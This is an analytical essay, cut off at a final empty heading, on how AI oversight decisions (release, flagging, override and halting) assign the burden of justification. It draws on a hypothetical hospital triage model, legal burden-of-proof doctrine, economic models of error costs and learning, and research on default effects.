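# Who should bear the burden of justification in AI oversight decisions

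## What a burden of justification is and where AI oversight imposes one

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to sort patients, score loan applicants or moderate posts usually appoint people to oversee it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In practice, this means deciding whether to approve a system for staff to use, send one of its outputs for review, depart from its advice or switch it off.

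In most AI oversight decisions, only one side has to explain itself. A burden of justification is one party's duty to give adequate reasons before it may depart from the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody meets the burden. Courts have long used a version of this idea, the burden of proof. In AI oversight, a statute may impose the burden, but so may a hospital ward protocol or a text box that opens only when a user clicks "disagree".

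### One model, four decisions

The emergency department of a hypothetical hospital wants a triage model. The program would read each new arrival's ambulance notes, vital signs and patient record, then assign an urgency level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait for hours).

Release is the decision to make a model available, to staff or to the public. Here a safety committee decides, and it requires the head of emergency medicine, who wants the model, to show that it sorts patients at least as well as the nurses do now. If she offers no evidence, the nurses keep triaging by hand. Real hospitals often have to write such rules themselves because, as Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* points out, American health care has no single gatekeeper for AI like the one it has for drugs. UC Davis Health applied something close to this rule to the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital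 signs. It piloted the device alongside its existing monitors and declined to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage, without anyone having to prove that the sensor did harm.

Suppose the committee approves the triage model. One evening it assigns level 4 to an elderly man whose daughter says he has been confused since the morning. A nurse can flag the score, marking it as needing review, but only if she chooses a reason from a list. Otherwise the score passes without a second look. A program can also flag an output, case or person, and often nobody has to justify that flag before staff must review it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, though he estimates that about half are false positives.

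The nurse in the example could also treat the man as a level 2. That would be an override, a human decision that departs from what a model or algorithm recommended. The software allows it only if she types a justification; otherwise, level 4 stands. The burden was less formal for Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. A sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug instead. By Hart's account, he had to argue on the spot for departing from the alert, which was already backed by a protocol.

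Three months after launch, a charge nurse at the hypothetical hospital suspects that the model keeps assigning low urgency to confused elderly patients who turn out to have sepsis. She considers a halt, which means stopping a system that is already running or on the market. Hospital policy keeps the model on by default but lets any charge nurse switch it off if she sends the medical director a written case for doing so.

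So this hospital makes the model's sponsor give reasons until launch day, and the model's critics give them from then on. The way different people drafted a purchasing rule, two software screens and a policy memo can produce this result without anyone on the committee intending it.

### What a burden consists of

The default outcome is what happens if nobody offers a justification, so the burden falls on the party who would lose under that default. In the halting policy, the model keeps running by default, so the charge nurse bears the burden. This description is still incomplete because it doesn't specify how hard her task is.

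A burden of justification includes a standard, meaning how strong the reasons or evidence must be to meet it. The medical director might accept one alarming chart, require a pattern across fifty patients, or insist on a statistical comparison with triage by hand. Courts also use different standards. An American civil plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The right standard depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

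It also matters who judges the reasons. A medical director who championed the purchase is harder to convince than a safety committee with no stake in it, and nobody judges reasons typed into a text field that is never opened, although the person typing may not know that. The timing matters too. If the charge nurse must convince the director before she switches the model off, it keeps sorting patients while they argue, which doesn't happen if she may switch it off at once and explain by noon the next day. Both policies can put the burden on the same person and set the same standard, but the second is much easier to follow in the middle of the night.

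Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups with different access to support. Advisers could change the result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the system, reports that advisers had to type a justification when they made a change, but not when they accepted the algorithm's result. The software recorded each change and the reasons for it, and superiors could consult the record.

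### Producing evidence and persuading someone

"You must give reasons" can mean two different things, which lawyers took a long time to distinguish. A burden of production is a duty to present some evidence. A burden of persuasion is a duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Disability and death benefit claims from American coal mines and docks provide a clear example. Judges at the US Department of Labor decided these claims under a "true doubt" rule: when the evidence on both sides was equally good, the claimant won. Andrew Ondecko, a miner for 31 years, won an award partly on that basis. So did the widow of Michael Santoro, who had hurt his back and neck at work and died of nerve cancer soon after the diagnosis. The employers objected that federal law puts the "burden of proof" on the party who asks for an order. The Department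 answered that the phrase covered only production, so claimants who had brought evidence had met their burden. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices disagreed with the Department. They read the phrase to mean persuasion, as lawyers would have understood it when Congress passed the law in 1946, and struck down the true doubt rule. On the same medical facts, a claimant would now lose a tie instead of winning it.

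The opinion also traces a distinction between the two duties to a Massachusetts case of 1833. The duty to persuade stays with the party that starts with it, but the duty to produce evidence can pass to the other side once the first party has made enough of a case to need an answer.

If the charge nurse who has a suspicion about sepsis carries only a burden of production, three charts of septic patients whom the model scored as level 4 might be enough, and the hospital or the vendor then has to persuade the director that the model should stay on. If she also carries the burden of persuasion, she still has to convince the director that the model should be turned off. Suppose the vendor replies that nurses working by hand miss such patients too, and that nobody has counted, and the director cannot tell who is right. The director then turns the model off if the vendor carries the burden of persuasion,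 and leaves it running if the nurse does. Such deadlocks are probably common with new systems, because few people have counted anything yet.

Policies that grant a power to stop a system often do not specify who bears the burden of justification, but someone still bears it. The Supreme Court faced a similar gap in disputes over schooling for disabled children, where the statute did not assign the burden of proof. JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005) reproduces the reasoning. The justices began from the ordinary rule, which has exceptions, that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, and held that parents who challenge a school's programme must prove it inadequate. A hospital does not have to follow the Court, but a director whose policy does not cover ties will quite likely do what the justices did and ask the person who wants a change to make the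 case for it.

### Authority and liability

A burden of justification is different from authority, which concerns who may decide, though the two are easily confused. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) borrow a definition of control from management research, the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and use the word only for what people do before or while a system runs. Authority to stop a model is control in this sense. The EU's AI Act aims at this kind of control with its provisions on overriding and stopping high-risk systems. Neither the definition nor a grant of authority specifies how much justification the person who makes the decision must give.

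*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm ignored her patient's leukemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. However good her reasons were, Beebe did not have the authority to make the decision herself.

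The Polish advisers had formal authority to override, but they had to record a justification for doing so. The EDPS reports that some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged overrides or even banned them, which took that authority away. It also lists heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to override, so the justification text box cannot fully explain the advisers' reluctance.

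The invented hospital example isolates the effect of a burden of justification. Suppose the charge nurse has complete authority to switch off the model at any hour, and nobody can reverse her until morning. If she switches it off, she must write a three-page case with patient numbers before her shift ends, addressed to the director who bought the system. The waiting room is full. If she leaves the model on, she writes nothing, and if it later turns out to have been working properly, nobody will ask her why she left it alone. She may well decide to watch it for another week, even though she still has full authority to stop it. Because she filed nothing, the hospital has no record that she considered a halt, and an administrator who counts halts and finds none could easily conclude that nobody had doubts.

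Liability concerns who pays after a failure. Manheim and Homewood class it as a remedy, along with the right to appeal an automated decision. A burden of justification applies earlier, when the decision is made, and can fall on a different party. If the confused man's family sues, the hospital may have to pay, even though it was a nurse who had to give reasons that evening.

The two affect each other, mostly through fear. The EDPS observes that operators may leave a system's output alone because they worry about the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. Having to type a justification under their own name makes that worry more concrete. But the EDPS also warns that when automated systems fail, the person operating them often gets the blame, which could happen to a nurse who followed the model as well as to one who overrode it. Only evidence about how operators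 actually behave can settle how the two fears balance.

### False stops and missed harms

Overseers can make two kinds of error. A false stop is blocking, halting, flagging or overriding something that was safe or correct. A missed harm is letting something proceed that was harmful or wrong. The EDPS gives an everyday example of each. A bank that marks a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer, while a screening system that overlooks a breast cancer may lead to a death. Both terms describe what happens to the model or its output, so a nurse who treats a patient sooner than the model's level 4 rating calls for makes a false stop if that rating was right, even though she speeds up his care.

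When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of justification determines which kind of error results. Suppose that over several years a group of hospitals receives 40 requests to halt a model, all with evenly balanced evidence, and that the model is in fact faulty in 20 of them. If the person requesting the halt must persuade, all 40 models stay on, and the hospitals miss 20 harms and make no false stops. If the model's defender must persuade, the hospitals turn off all 40, making 20 false stops and missing no harms. The total is 20 mistakes either way, and moving the burden can lower it only if doing so also pushes somebody to find better evidence.

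When the standard of proof is demanding, the burden of justification decides more than ties. If statistical proof is required, whoever bears the burden, whether the charge nurse or the vendor trying to keep the model on, loses some cases in which the evidence is favourable but falls short of proof.

For each decision about the triage model, the hospital could place the burden on either side:

| Decision | Burden on whoever wants the model or its output to proceed | Burden on whoever wants to stop it |
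|---|---|---|
| Release | The sponsor must show that the model is safe enough; otherwise nurses keep triaging by hand. | An objector must show that it is unsafe; otherwise it goes live as planned. |
| Flag | Someone must give a reason to clear a score; otherwise the score waits for review. | Someone must give a reason to flag a score; otherwise it passes without review. |
| Override | A nurse must justify following the model; otherwise her own assessment stands. | A nurse must justify departing from the model; otherwise its level stands. |
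| Halt | After a complaint, the hospital or vendor must justify keeping the model on; otherwise it goes off. | The person who complains must justify switching it off; otherwise it stays on. |

Which column should apply in each row, and should it be the same one in every row? A committee may spend months deciding on a single release, whereas a nurse may have only seconds to decide about an override, many times a shift, with the patient in front of her.

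## How error costs and access to information set the burden

Whether the hospital should demand reasons from the triage model's sponsor or from its critics depends, to begin with, on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model is harmful, M the cost of a missed harm and F the cost of a false stop. If the hospital leaves the model on, it can expect to lose p × M. If it switches the model off, it can expect to lose (1 − p) × F, since switching off is a mistake only when the model is sound. Switching off is therefore the cheaper course when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

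p > F / (F + M)

If keeping a harmful triage model and stopping a safe one would be equally bad, the hospital should stop the model once the probability that it is harmful passes 50%. But suppose keeping a harmful model would be 19 times as bad, because septic patients get worse in the waiting room while a needless return to triage by hand mostly means overtime. If F is the harm from a needless stop, the threshold falls to F / (F + 19F), or 5%.

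Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues for weighing the two errors this way by comparing judges with doctors. A sensible doctor wouldn't operate just because a disease was more likely than not, but would also consider what surgery does to a healthy patient and what the disease does to an untreated one. Kaplow also points out that high stakes alone don't move the threshold. If false stops and missed harms both become ten times as bad, F / (F + M) doesn't change. Someone who wants to make stopping easier has to show that missed harms have become worse relative to false stops.

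Kaplow reserves this simple weighing for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a business or authorising a drug. When courts punish past conduct, people adjust to the rule in advance. A low standard of proof deters harmless acts as well as harmful ones. Raising it can even increase the number of wrongful findings, because more people then do the harmless things that sometimes get them taken to court. Most AI oversight concerns what a system will do next, so the threshold fits it fairly well, but developers also adjust in advance. If hospitals halt triage models at 5%, vendors may test more carefully or stop selling them, and the formula accounts for neither reaction.

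### When there is little evidence

Overseers rarely know p, so they start from a prior, the probability of harm they would assign before seeing evidence about this particular model, and revise it as evidence comes in. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal standards amount to a threshold for the strength of that evidence. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the model were harmful than if it were sound. Multiplying the prior odds of harm by this ratio gives the new odds, and the hospital should stop the model when the new odds exceed F/M.

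Suppose one in ten triage models of this type is harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The charge nurse brings three worrying charts that are twice as likely with a faulty model as with a sound one. The odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If leaving a harmful model on and switching off a sound one are equally bad, the model stays on. If leaving a harmful model on is 19 times as bad, the model should be switched off once the probability of harm exceeds 5%. The 10% prior already exceeds that threshold, so the model should have been off before the nurse brought any charts. Even without the charts, the vendor would need evidence at least 2.1 times as likely to come from a sound model as from a faulty one to justify switching it back on.

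Now suppose only one in fifty such models is harmful, a prior of 2%. The nurse's three charts raise it to about 4%, so the model stays on even at the 5% threshold, although her evidence and the error costs are the same as before. If her evidence had been a thousand times more likely to come from a faulty model than from a sound one, the hospital should have stopped the model under either prior. When the evidence is weak, the prior decides the case, and a new kind of system may have no track record from which to estimate one. An administrator who writes "the model stays on unless someone proves otherwise" is assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that faulty models are rare or that stopping a sound one does a lot of harm.

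### Who should produce the evidence

Agreeing on a 5% threshold doesn't settle who has to run the tests. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show why with an example about a videotape, using "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. Both parties to a lawsuit know what an undisputed tape shows, and both expect the court to find for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. If nobody does, the court can conclude that the defendant was at fault, because an innocent defendant would have played it. The court can draw this inference whether it requires 1% or 99% certainty.

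The two economists propose assigning the burden to minimise spending on evidence. In their model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party never presents it. The expected cost of assigning the burden to a party is therefore the price that party pays for the evidence, multiplied by the chance that the evidence supports their side.

For example, a safety test might cost a developer 1 unit and a regulator 10, because the developer already has the model, the logs and the engineers. If p is the probability of harm, the expected cost is 10p when the regulator must show harm and 1 − p when the developer must show safety. Burdening the developer therefore costs less whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a 30% probability of harm, burdening the regulator costs 3 on average and burdening the developer costs 0.7. At 5%, burdening the regulator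 costs less, 0.5 against 0.95, because the regulator would seldom have a reason to present a test, even though its test is still ten times as expensive.

That reversal assumes that both sides already know what the evidence shows, which is a poor fit for AI. A regulator who doesn't know must run the test every time, at a cost of 10. Hay and Spier make a similar comparison for judges who investigate a case themselves. When the regulator lacks this information, putting the burden on the developer costs less at any probability of harm, even if the developer must also test every time. Outsiders' lack of information therefore strengthens the case for burdening the developer, beyond the difference in testing costs.

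Courts often assign the burden as if they had done this arithmetic. In tax court, American taxpayers generally have to support their own figures because they hold the records, even though the government is claiming the money. A surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient has to show that he took care, because careful surgeons almost never make that mistake. The hospital could adopt a similar rule for its triage model. If nearly every confused patient over 80 in the logs received a level 4, the vendor would have to explain why.

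Making the developer produce the evidence also lets it leave some out. Hay and Spier exclude this problem by assuming that a court sees all the evidence or none, since an opponent would supply whatever a party omitted. A hospital or regulator often cannot supply what a developer omits. Suppose a sound model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a harmful one passes 20% of the time by luck. A single pass is then 4.5 times as likely to come from a sound model. If the developer can run the test ten times, each run independent of the others, and submit only the best result, a harmful model will produce at least one pass 89% of the time and a sound one practically always. A submitted pass then barely helps the regulator tell the two apart. The developer can still pay for the testing, provided that the regulator picks the test or sees a register of every run.

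*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico 2008) raises a different objection, based on how litigation changes what people do before anyone sues. Sanchirico finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on that conduct. On this account, a regulator that wants developers to be careful should have to prove that they were careless. In Hay and Spier's model, by contrast, the assignment of the burden makes no difference to how careful people are if the law requires an efficient level of care and evidence costs little relative to the stakes. Sanchirico's finding matters most for penalties after an accident. A committee deciding whether to put a model into the emergency department next month mainly needs to know about the model, so I think the developer's access to information matters more there.

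### When the applicant pays for the research

Developers usually buy evidence a little at a time and can stop whenever they like. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modeled this with drug companies in mind, but the model also applies to anyone who needs permission to release a product. An applicant gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The applicant pays for research by the day, both see the results, and each result raises or lowers their shared belief that the product is good. The applicant continues until that belief is high enough to win approval or so low that more research isn't worth the money.

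An evaluator who had to decide immediately would approve once the probability that the product is good reached M / (F + M). This is equivalent to the stopping threshold: if a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false stop, the evaluator is indifferent between approving and stopping at 95% confidence that the product is good. When the decision can wait, the outcome depends on who can insist on more research.

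If the applicant can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops researching as soon as the evaluator would break even by approving, so the evaluator gains nothing on average from approval. If the evaluator can instead demand more results, it holds out for more than 95%, since the applicant pays for the research. Applicants respond by giving up earlier. An evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance therefore does better by setting it somewhat lower than it would otherwise demand, which keeps more applicants researching.

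A rough calculation shows why a higher standard of proof makes applicants more likely to quit. Research can't be expected, on average, to raise the estimated probability that a product is good. An applicant whose product now looks 30% likely to be good therefore has at most a 37.5% chance (30/80) of reaching an 80% standard, and at most a 31.6% chance (30/95) of reaching a 95% standard. If finishing the research would cost 35% of what approval is worth, the applicant would quit under the 95% standard but might continue under the 80% standard.

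Henry and Ottaviani find that whenever research costs money, applicants abandon too many good products, and they abandon more as the evaluator gets more demanding. No official orders these false stops, and no register records them. Missed harms become less common as the evaluator gets more demanding, and are most common when the applicant decides how much research is enough. If research were free and delay harmless, an evaluator who committed to a standard could avoid both errors. Once research becomes expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better by letting the applicant decide when to stop and apply.

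Even under that last result, the burden of persuasion stays with the applicant. The most powerful applicant in the model still has to bring the evaluator to the break-even point, so the result doesn't support releasing products without justification. The result also counts the applicant's profit as part of the social good and assumes that the evaluator speaks for everyone the product could hurt. A hospital that weighs only its own liability would reach the break-even point on too little evidence. Approval in the model is also permanent, whereas a hospital can often run a pilot and withdraw.

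### Waiting, and mistakes nobody can undo

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to build on a piece of wilderness. Owners who leave it alone this year can still build next year, but once they build, they can't get the wilderness back. Even owners who are indifferent to risk should therefore want more than a small expected profit before building, because waiting preserves the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

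Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 100 if sound and a loss of 100 if harmful, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Let p be the probability that it is harmful. If the choice is now or never, releasing it is better when p is below 50%. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is sound, but the delay would forfeit 25 of the benefit from a sound model. Releasing today yields 100(1 − p) − 100p on average, and waiting yields 75(1 − p), so releasing today is better only if p is below 20%. The formula for the threshold is the same, but a false stop now loses 25 instead of 100 because it lasts only a year.

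If the hospital can instead withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, the loss from a harmful model is 20, and immediate release is better than waiting as long as the probability of harm is below about 56%. Being able to withdraw the model therefore moves the burden from the people who want to proceed to the people who want to wait, even though the model is just as likely to be faulty.

The prospect of learning more later doesn't always favour caution. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, 2000) examines people who expect the science to improve. They have a reason to keep their options open, but also a reason to take more risk now, because they expect to be able to correct course. Which reason is stronger depends partly on their attitudes to risk.

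Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to AI spreading through an economy. In their model, the technology raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it can't stop using it. Their worked example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and leave half of the adopting sectors unable to stop. Damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability of one, to about 8% after 20 years. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

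In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because damage grows along with capability and a short delay sacrifices little by comparison when growth is fast. Companies bear only part of the damage, so left alone they adopt too early. One remedy they consider is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely while barring high-damage sectors until a set date. Such a rule could allow a timetabling program immediately but delay a triage model.

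Their planner learns simply by letting time pass. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm shows up before the second. Take a benefit of 1 per period, damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and a second period that counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody can learn anything, adoption pays only while p is below 25%. If use reveals harm and the planner can withdraw, full adoption yields 1 − 4p now and 0.9(1 − p) later, which is worthwhile up to about 39%. (The general formula in Gans's working paper has a sign error; the payoffs in his proof give this figure.)

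Working through his payoffs with these numbers gives the best share of the economy to open to the technology in the first period:

| Probability of harm | No learning | Use reveals harm, adoption reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, being able to learn about a technology makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one more willing to try it. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who can learn keeps the technology out of a third of the economy. At 26%, a planner who can't learn would adopt nothing, while one who can would try the technology in about half the economy.

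Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely about where harms show up. Gans accepts that laboratories work well for drugs and building materials, but doubts that they can reveal how students will respond to a chatbot over several years. The triage model could cause harms of both kinds. Engineers can run it on old patient records to see whether it underrates confused elderly patients, and the hospital can reasonably insist on that test before launch. Old records can't show whether nurses will stop checking patients once a screen displays a number, so for that harm it is better to run a small pilot that the hospital can end than to demand proof in advance.

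In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning from both use and the passage of time. They assume that a company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows, is a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. A company with private bad news may slow down by itself, and society loses nothing by letting it. A company with private good news can't exceed the cap until the regulator has learned the news too. The cap works like a burden of justification that applies at each increase in scale, rather than once at release. The paper leaves open where to set the cap and who should enforce it.

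### Precaution as a rule about burdens

Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the precautionary principle as calling for slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The column attributes this reasoning to the signatories of a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. The letter, which Gans quotes, called for safety protocols that would make such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If that means 95% certainty, the standard is right when a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false stop. If it means 99%, the missed harm has to be 99 times as bad.

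Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including the cautious one. Regulators who keep a drug off the market may protect some patients from side effects while others die without it. Switching off the triage model sends patients back to nurses, who also miss sepsis. Anyone who applies the principle only to the new technology counts the harm from using it (M) but leaves out the harm from restricting it (F).

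The threshold formula can account for this objection, since deaths that result from a stop belong in F, but then precaution seems to add nothing to ordinary arithmetic. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version for cases where that arithmetic can't be done reliably. He borrows John Rawls's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He limits it to situations in which nobody has reliable probabilities, the alternatives to caution could end in something unacceptable, and people care little about what they might gain beyond what caution already secures. The threat must also be realistic.

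The triage model doesn't qualify, because the hospital can count its errors and people care about getting very sick patients treated faster. A model that might help someone make a new pathogen comes closer, because nobody can reliably estimate p. Even there, Gardiner's condition about gains is hard to satisfy if the same model might speed up work on vaccines. Holding it back could then carry its own catastrophic risk, which is Sunstein's objection. Gardiner's version gives good grounds for making developers rule out catastrophe before a release when society can live comfortably without the product for a while, but much weaker grounds when it can't.

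Taking irreversibility into account provides some of the same protection while still using probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large justifies a longer delay, even when the expected damage is small.

### Liberty and the claims of people at risk

Many philosophers would assign the burden before anyone had estimated F or M, rather than trade one against the other. John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict or prohibit. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), called this the presumption in favour of liberty: lawmakers should leave people free unless they have a good reason to interfere. On this view, a government that bans a model would have to justify the ban to its developer, even if a mistaken ban would do very little harm, and the developer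 would not have to justify having built the model.

This presumption covers only part of AI oversight. Mill and Feinberg both accept that preventing harm to others can be a good reason for coercion, and the risks of a triage model fall on patients who never chose it. Many oversight decisions also don't coerce anyone. When UC Davis Health declined to adopt the BioButton, it didn't restrict the manufacturer's freedom, because the manufacturer had no right to the hospital's business. The presumption applies fully to statutes and bans, but hardly at all to a safety committee deciding what its own staff will use.

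People exposed to a risk have their own claim to a justification. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Rainer Forst, in *The Right to Justification* (2012), argues that people are entitled to reasons for the rules and arrangements that govern them. On either view, the hospital owes the confused man at level 4 an explanation of why it lets this model rank him, even if the model is almost certainly sound.

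The patient's claim to be given reasons can conflict with the cheapest-evidence rule. If the probability of harm is 5% and both sides know what the test shows, then by Hay and Spier's arithmetic the developer shouldn't have to produce any evidence, because that saves about half the price of a test. The patient could fairly reply that this saving is no reason for him to accept the risk without an explanation. But his claim doesn't settle whether the model should run, because a patient who would die without the model has as strong a complaint against switching it off as he has against leaving it on. He can insist that whoever exposes him to the risk give reasons for it, and those reasons may be good enough.

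When a decision restricts a person instead of stopping a product, liberty and the claim to reasons place the burden of justification on the same party. If a benefits office freezes someone's payments because a program has flagged her, the office is both restricting her and exposing her to the program's mistakes. Under either principle, the office must justify the freeze.

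## What defaults and required reasons do to decisions

So far, this report has assumed that the nurse, the vendor and the benefits office weigh what a decision is worth and act on the answer. People who oversee AI at work are also busy, tired and aware of their colleagues, and they usually face a screen on which one option goes through by default while the other needs a typed reason. Psychologists and economists have studied defaults for decades, mostly in pensions, organ donation and shopping. The best trials of typed reasons come from American clinics. Very little of this research involves AI, so how much of it applies to AI oversight depends on why the effects occur.

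### Why people stay with the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons people may keep a preselected option. The first is ease, since switching takes effort. The second is endorsement, where people read the default as advice because they assume that whoever set it knows the subject and means well. The third is endowment, where people feel they already have the option and so count what they give up by switching as a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size.

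All three could influence the nurse who doubts the level 4. Typing a reason takes a minute that she doesn't have. The hospital bought the model, so it presumably wants her to follow it. And if she moves the confused man up to level 2, somebody else waits longer, and she will feel more responsible for that wait than for the man's. People also regret a bad outcome more when they caused it by acting than when they let things take their course, according to *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the plan for a trial with doctors.

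The right remedy depends on the cause. A shorter form helps if the nurse stays at level 4 because changing it takes effort, but not if she takes the score as an instruction. To find out which cause matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each of the studies they had collected involved each cause. Defaults had larger effects when the design suggested advice or made the option look like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference. Forms may still matter, because the ratings were rough and the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to leave the default. Governments do vary this difficulty. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later began to require a notarised statement.

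Typing a justification takes more effort than ticking a box and less than visiting a notary. One study of a tick box, at a hospital in Birmingham, England, had a discouraging result. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Two Nudges in a Hospital's Electronic Prescribing System*, Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues (2022) showed doctors a message about cost whenever they chose the more expensive of two nearly identical bowel drugs, and required them to tick a box to continue. Two versions of the message ran for six months each, and neither changed prescribing. The doctors may not have cared about the price, so the study can't show whether the message or the tick box was too weak to change their choices.

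An organisation can also do without a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose. Almost the whole gap between the two defaults therefore came from people who would have agreed if asked but didn't change a default of no. A triage screen with nothing preselected would likewise require the nurse to say whether she agrees with a level 4, so the hospital wouldn't have to guess her view from her silence.

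### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, a default raised uptake of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. The effect varied a lot across datasets. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

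Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, looked more widely at nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Across more than 200 studies, they found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43, and 0.62 for defaults alone. They also found that small studies reported suspiciously large effects. Journals prefer positive results, so a small study that happens to find a large effect is more likely to be published than one that finds none.

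When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for publication bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Despite the paper's title, the results don't show that defaults are ineffective. Defaults belong to a group of nudges that rearrange the options. For that group the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an effect about as well as no effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that only supply information, such as labels, the evidence favoured no effect by 34 to one. The correction therefore weakens the case for labels far more than the case for defaults.

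The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared academic trials of nudges with trials that specialist "nudge units" had run for governments. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the others. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, a paper on stair use that cites these figures, suggests that publication bias may explain much of the gap. But nudge units mostly test the wording of letters and messages, so the comparison is only weak evidence about defaults.

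Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used data collected by Mertens and colleagues to reach the conclusion in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. That conclusion seems the safest one for defaults too. Defaults often affect decisions, probably by less than 27 points on average, but a hospital can't look up the effect of its own default. To measure it, the hospital would have to set the default one way on some wards and the other way on others, then compare the decisions. It also can't rely on a warning to cancel the effect. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, nudges work about as well on people who know about them, though the effect depends on whether the person already wanted the favoured option.

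The effect of a default can also shrink over time. Automatic pension enrolment is the standard example of a successful default. White cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which 86% of new employees joined their employer's plan when joining was the default and 50% when they had to sign up. But employees who have to sign up often do so a few years later, and many who joined automatically change jobs and take the money out. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues accounted for such changes in nine American plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income.

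Something similar could happen with a default that keeps the triage model running. If staff have good reasons to switch it off, some of them will eventually write the case, and the default will have delayed the switch-off by months rather than years. The effect can't shrink over time when a decision happens only once. Unlike a pension saver, who can change her mind any month, the confused man goes through triage once that evening.

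### Antibiotics and the written reason

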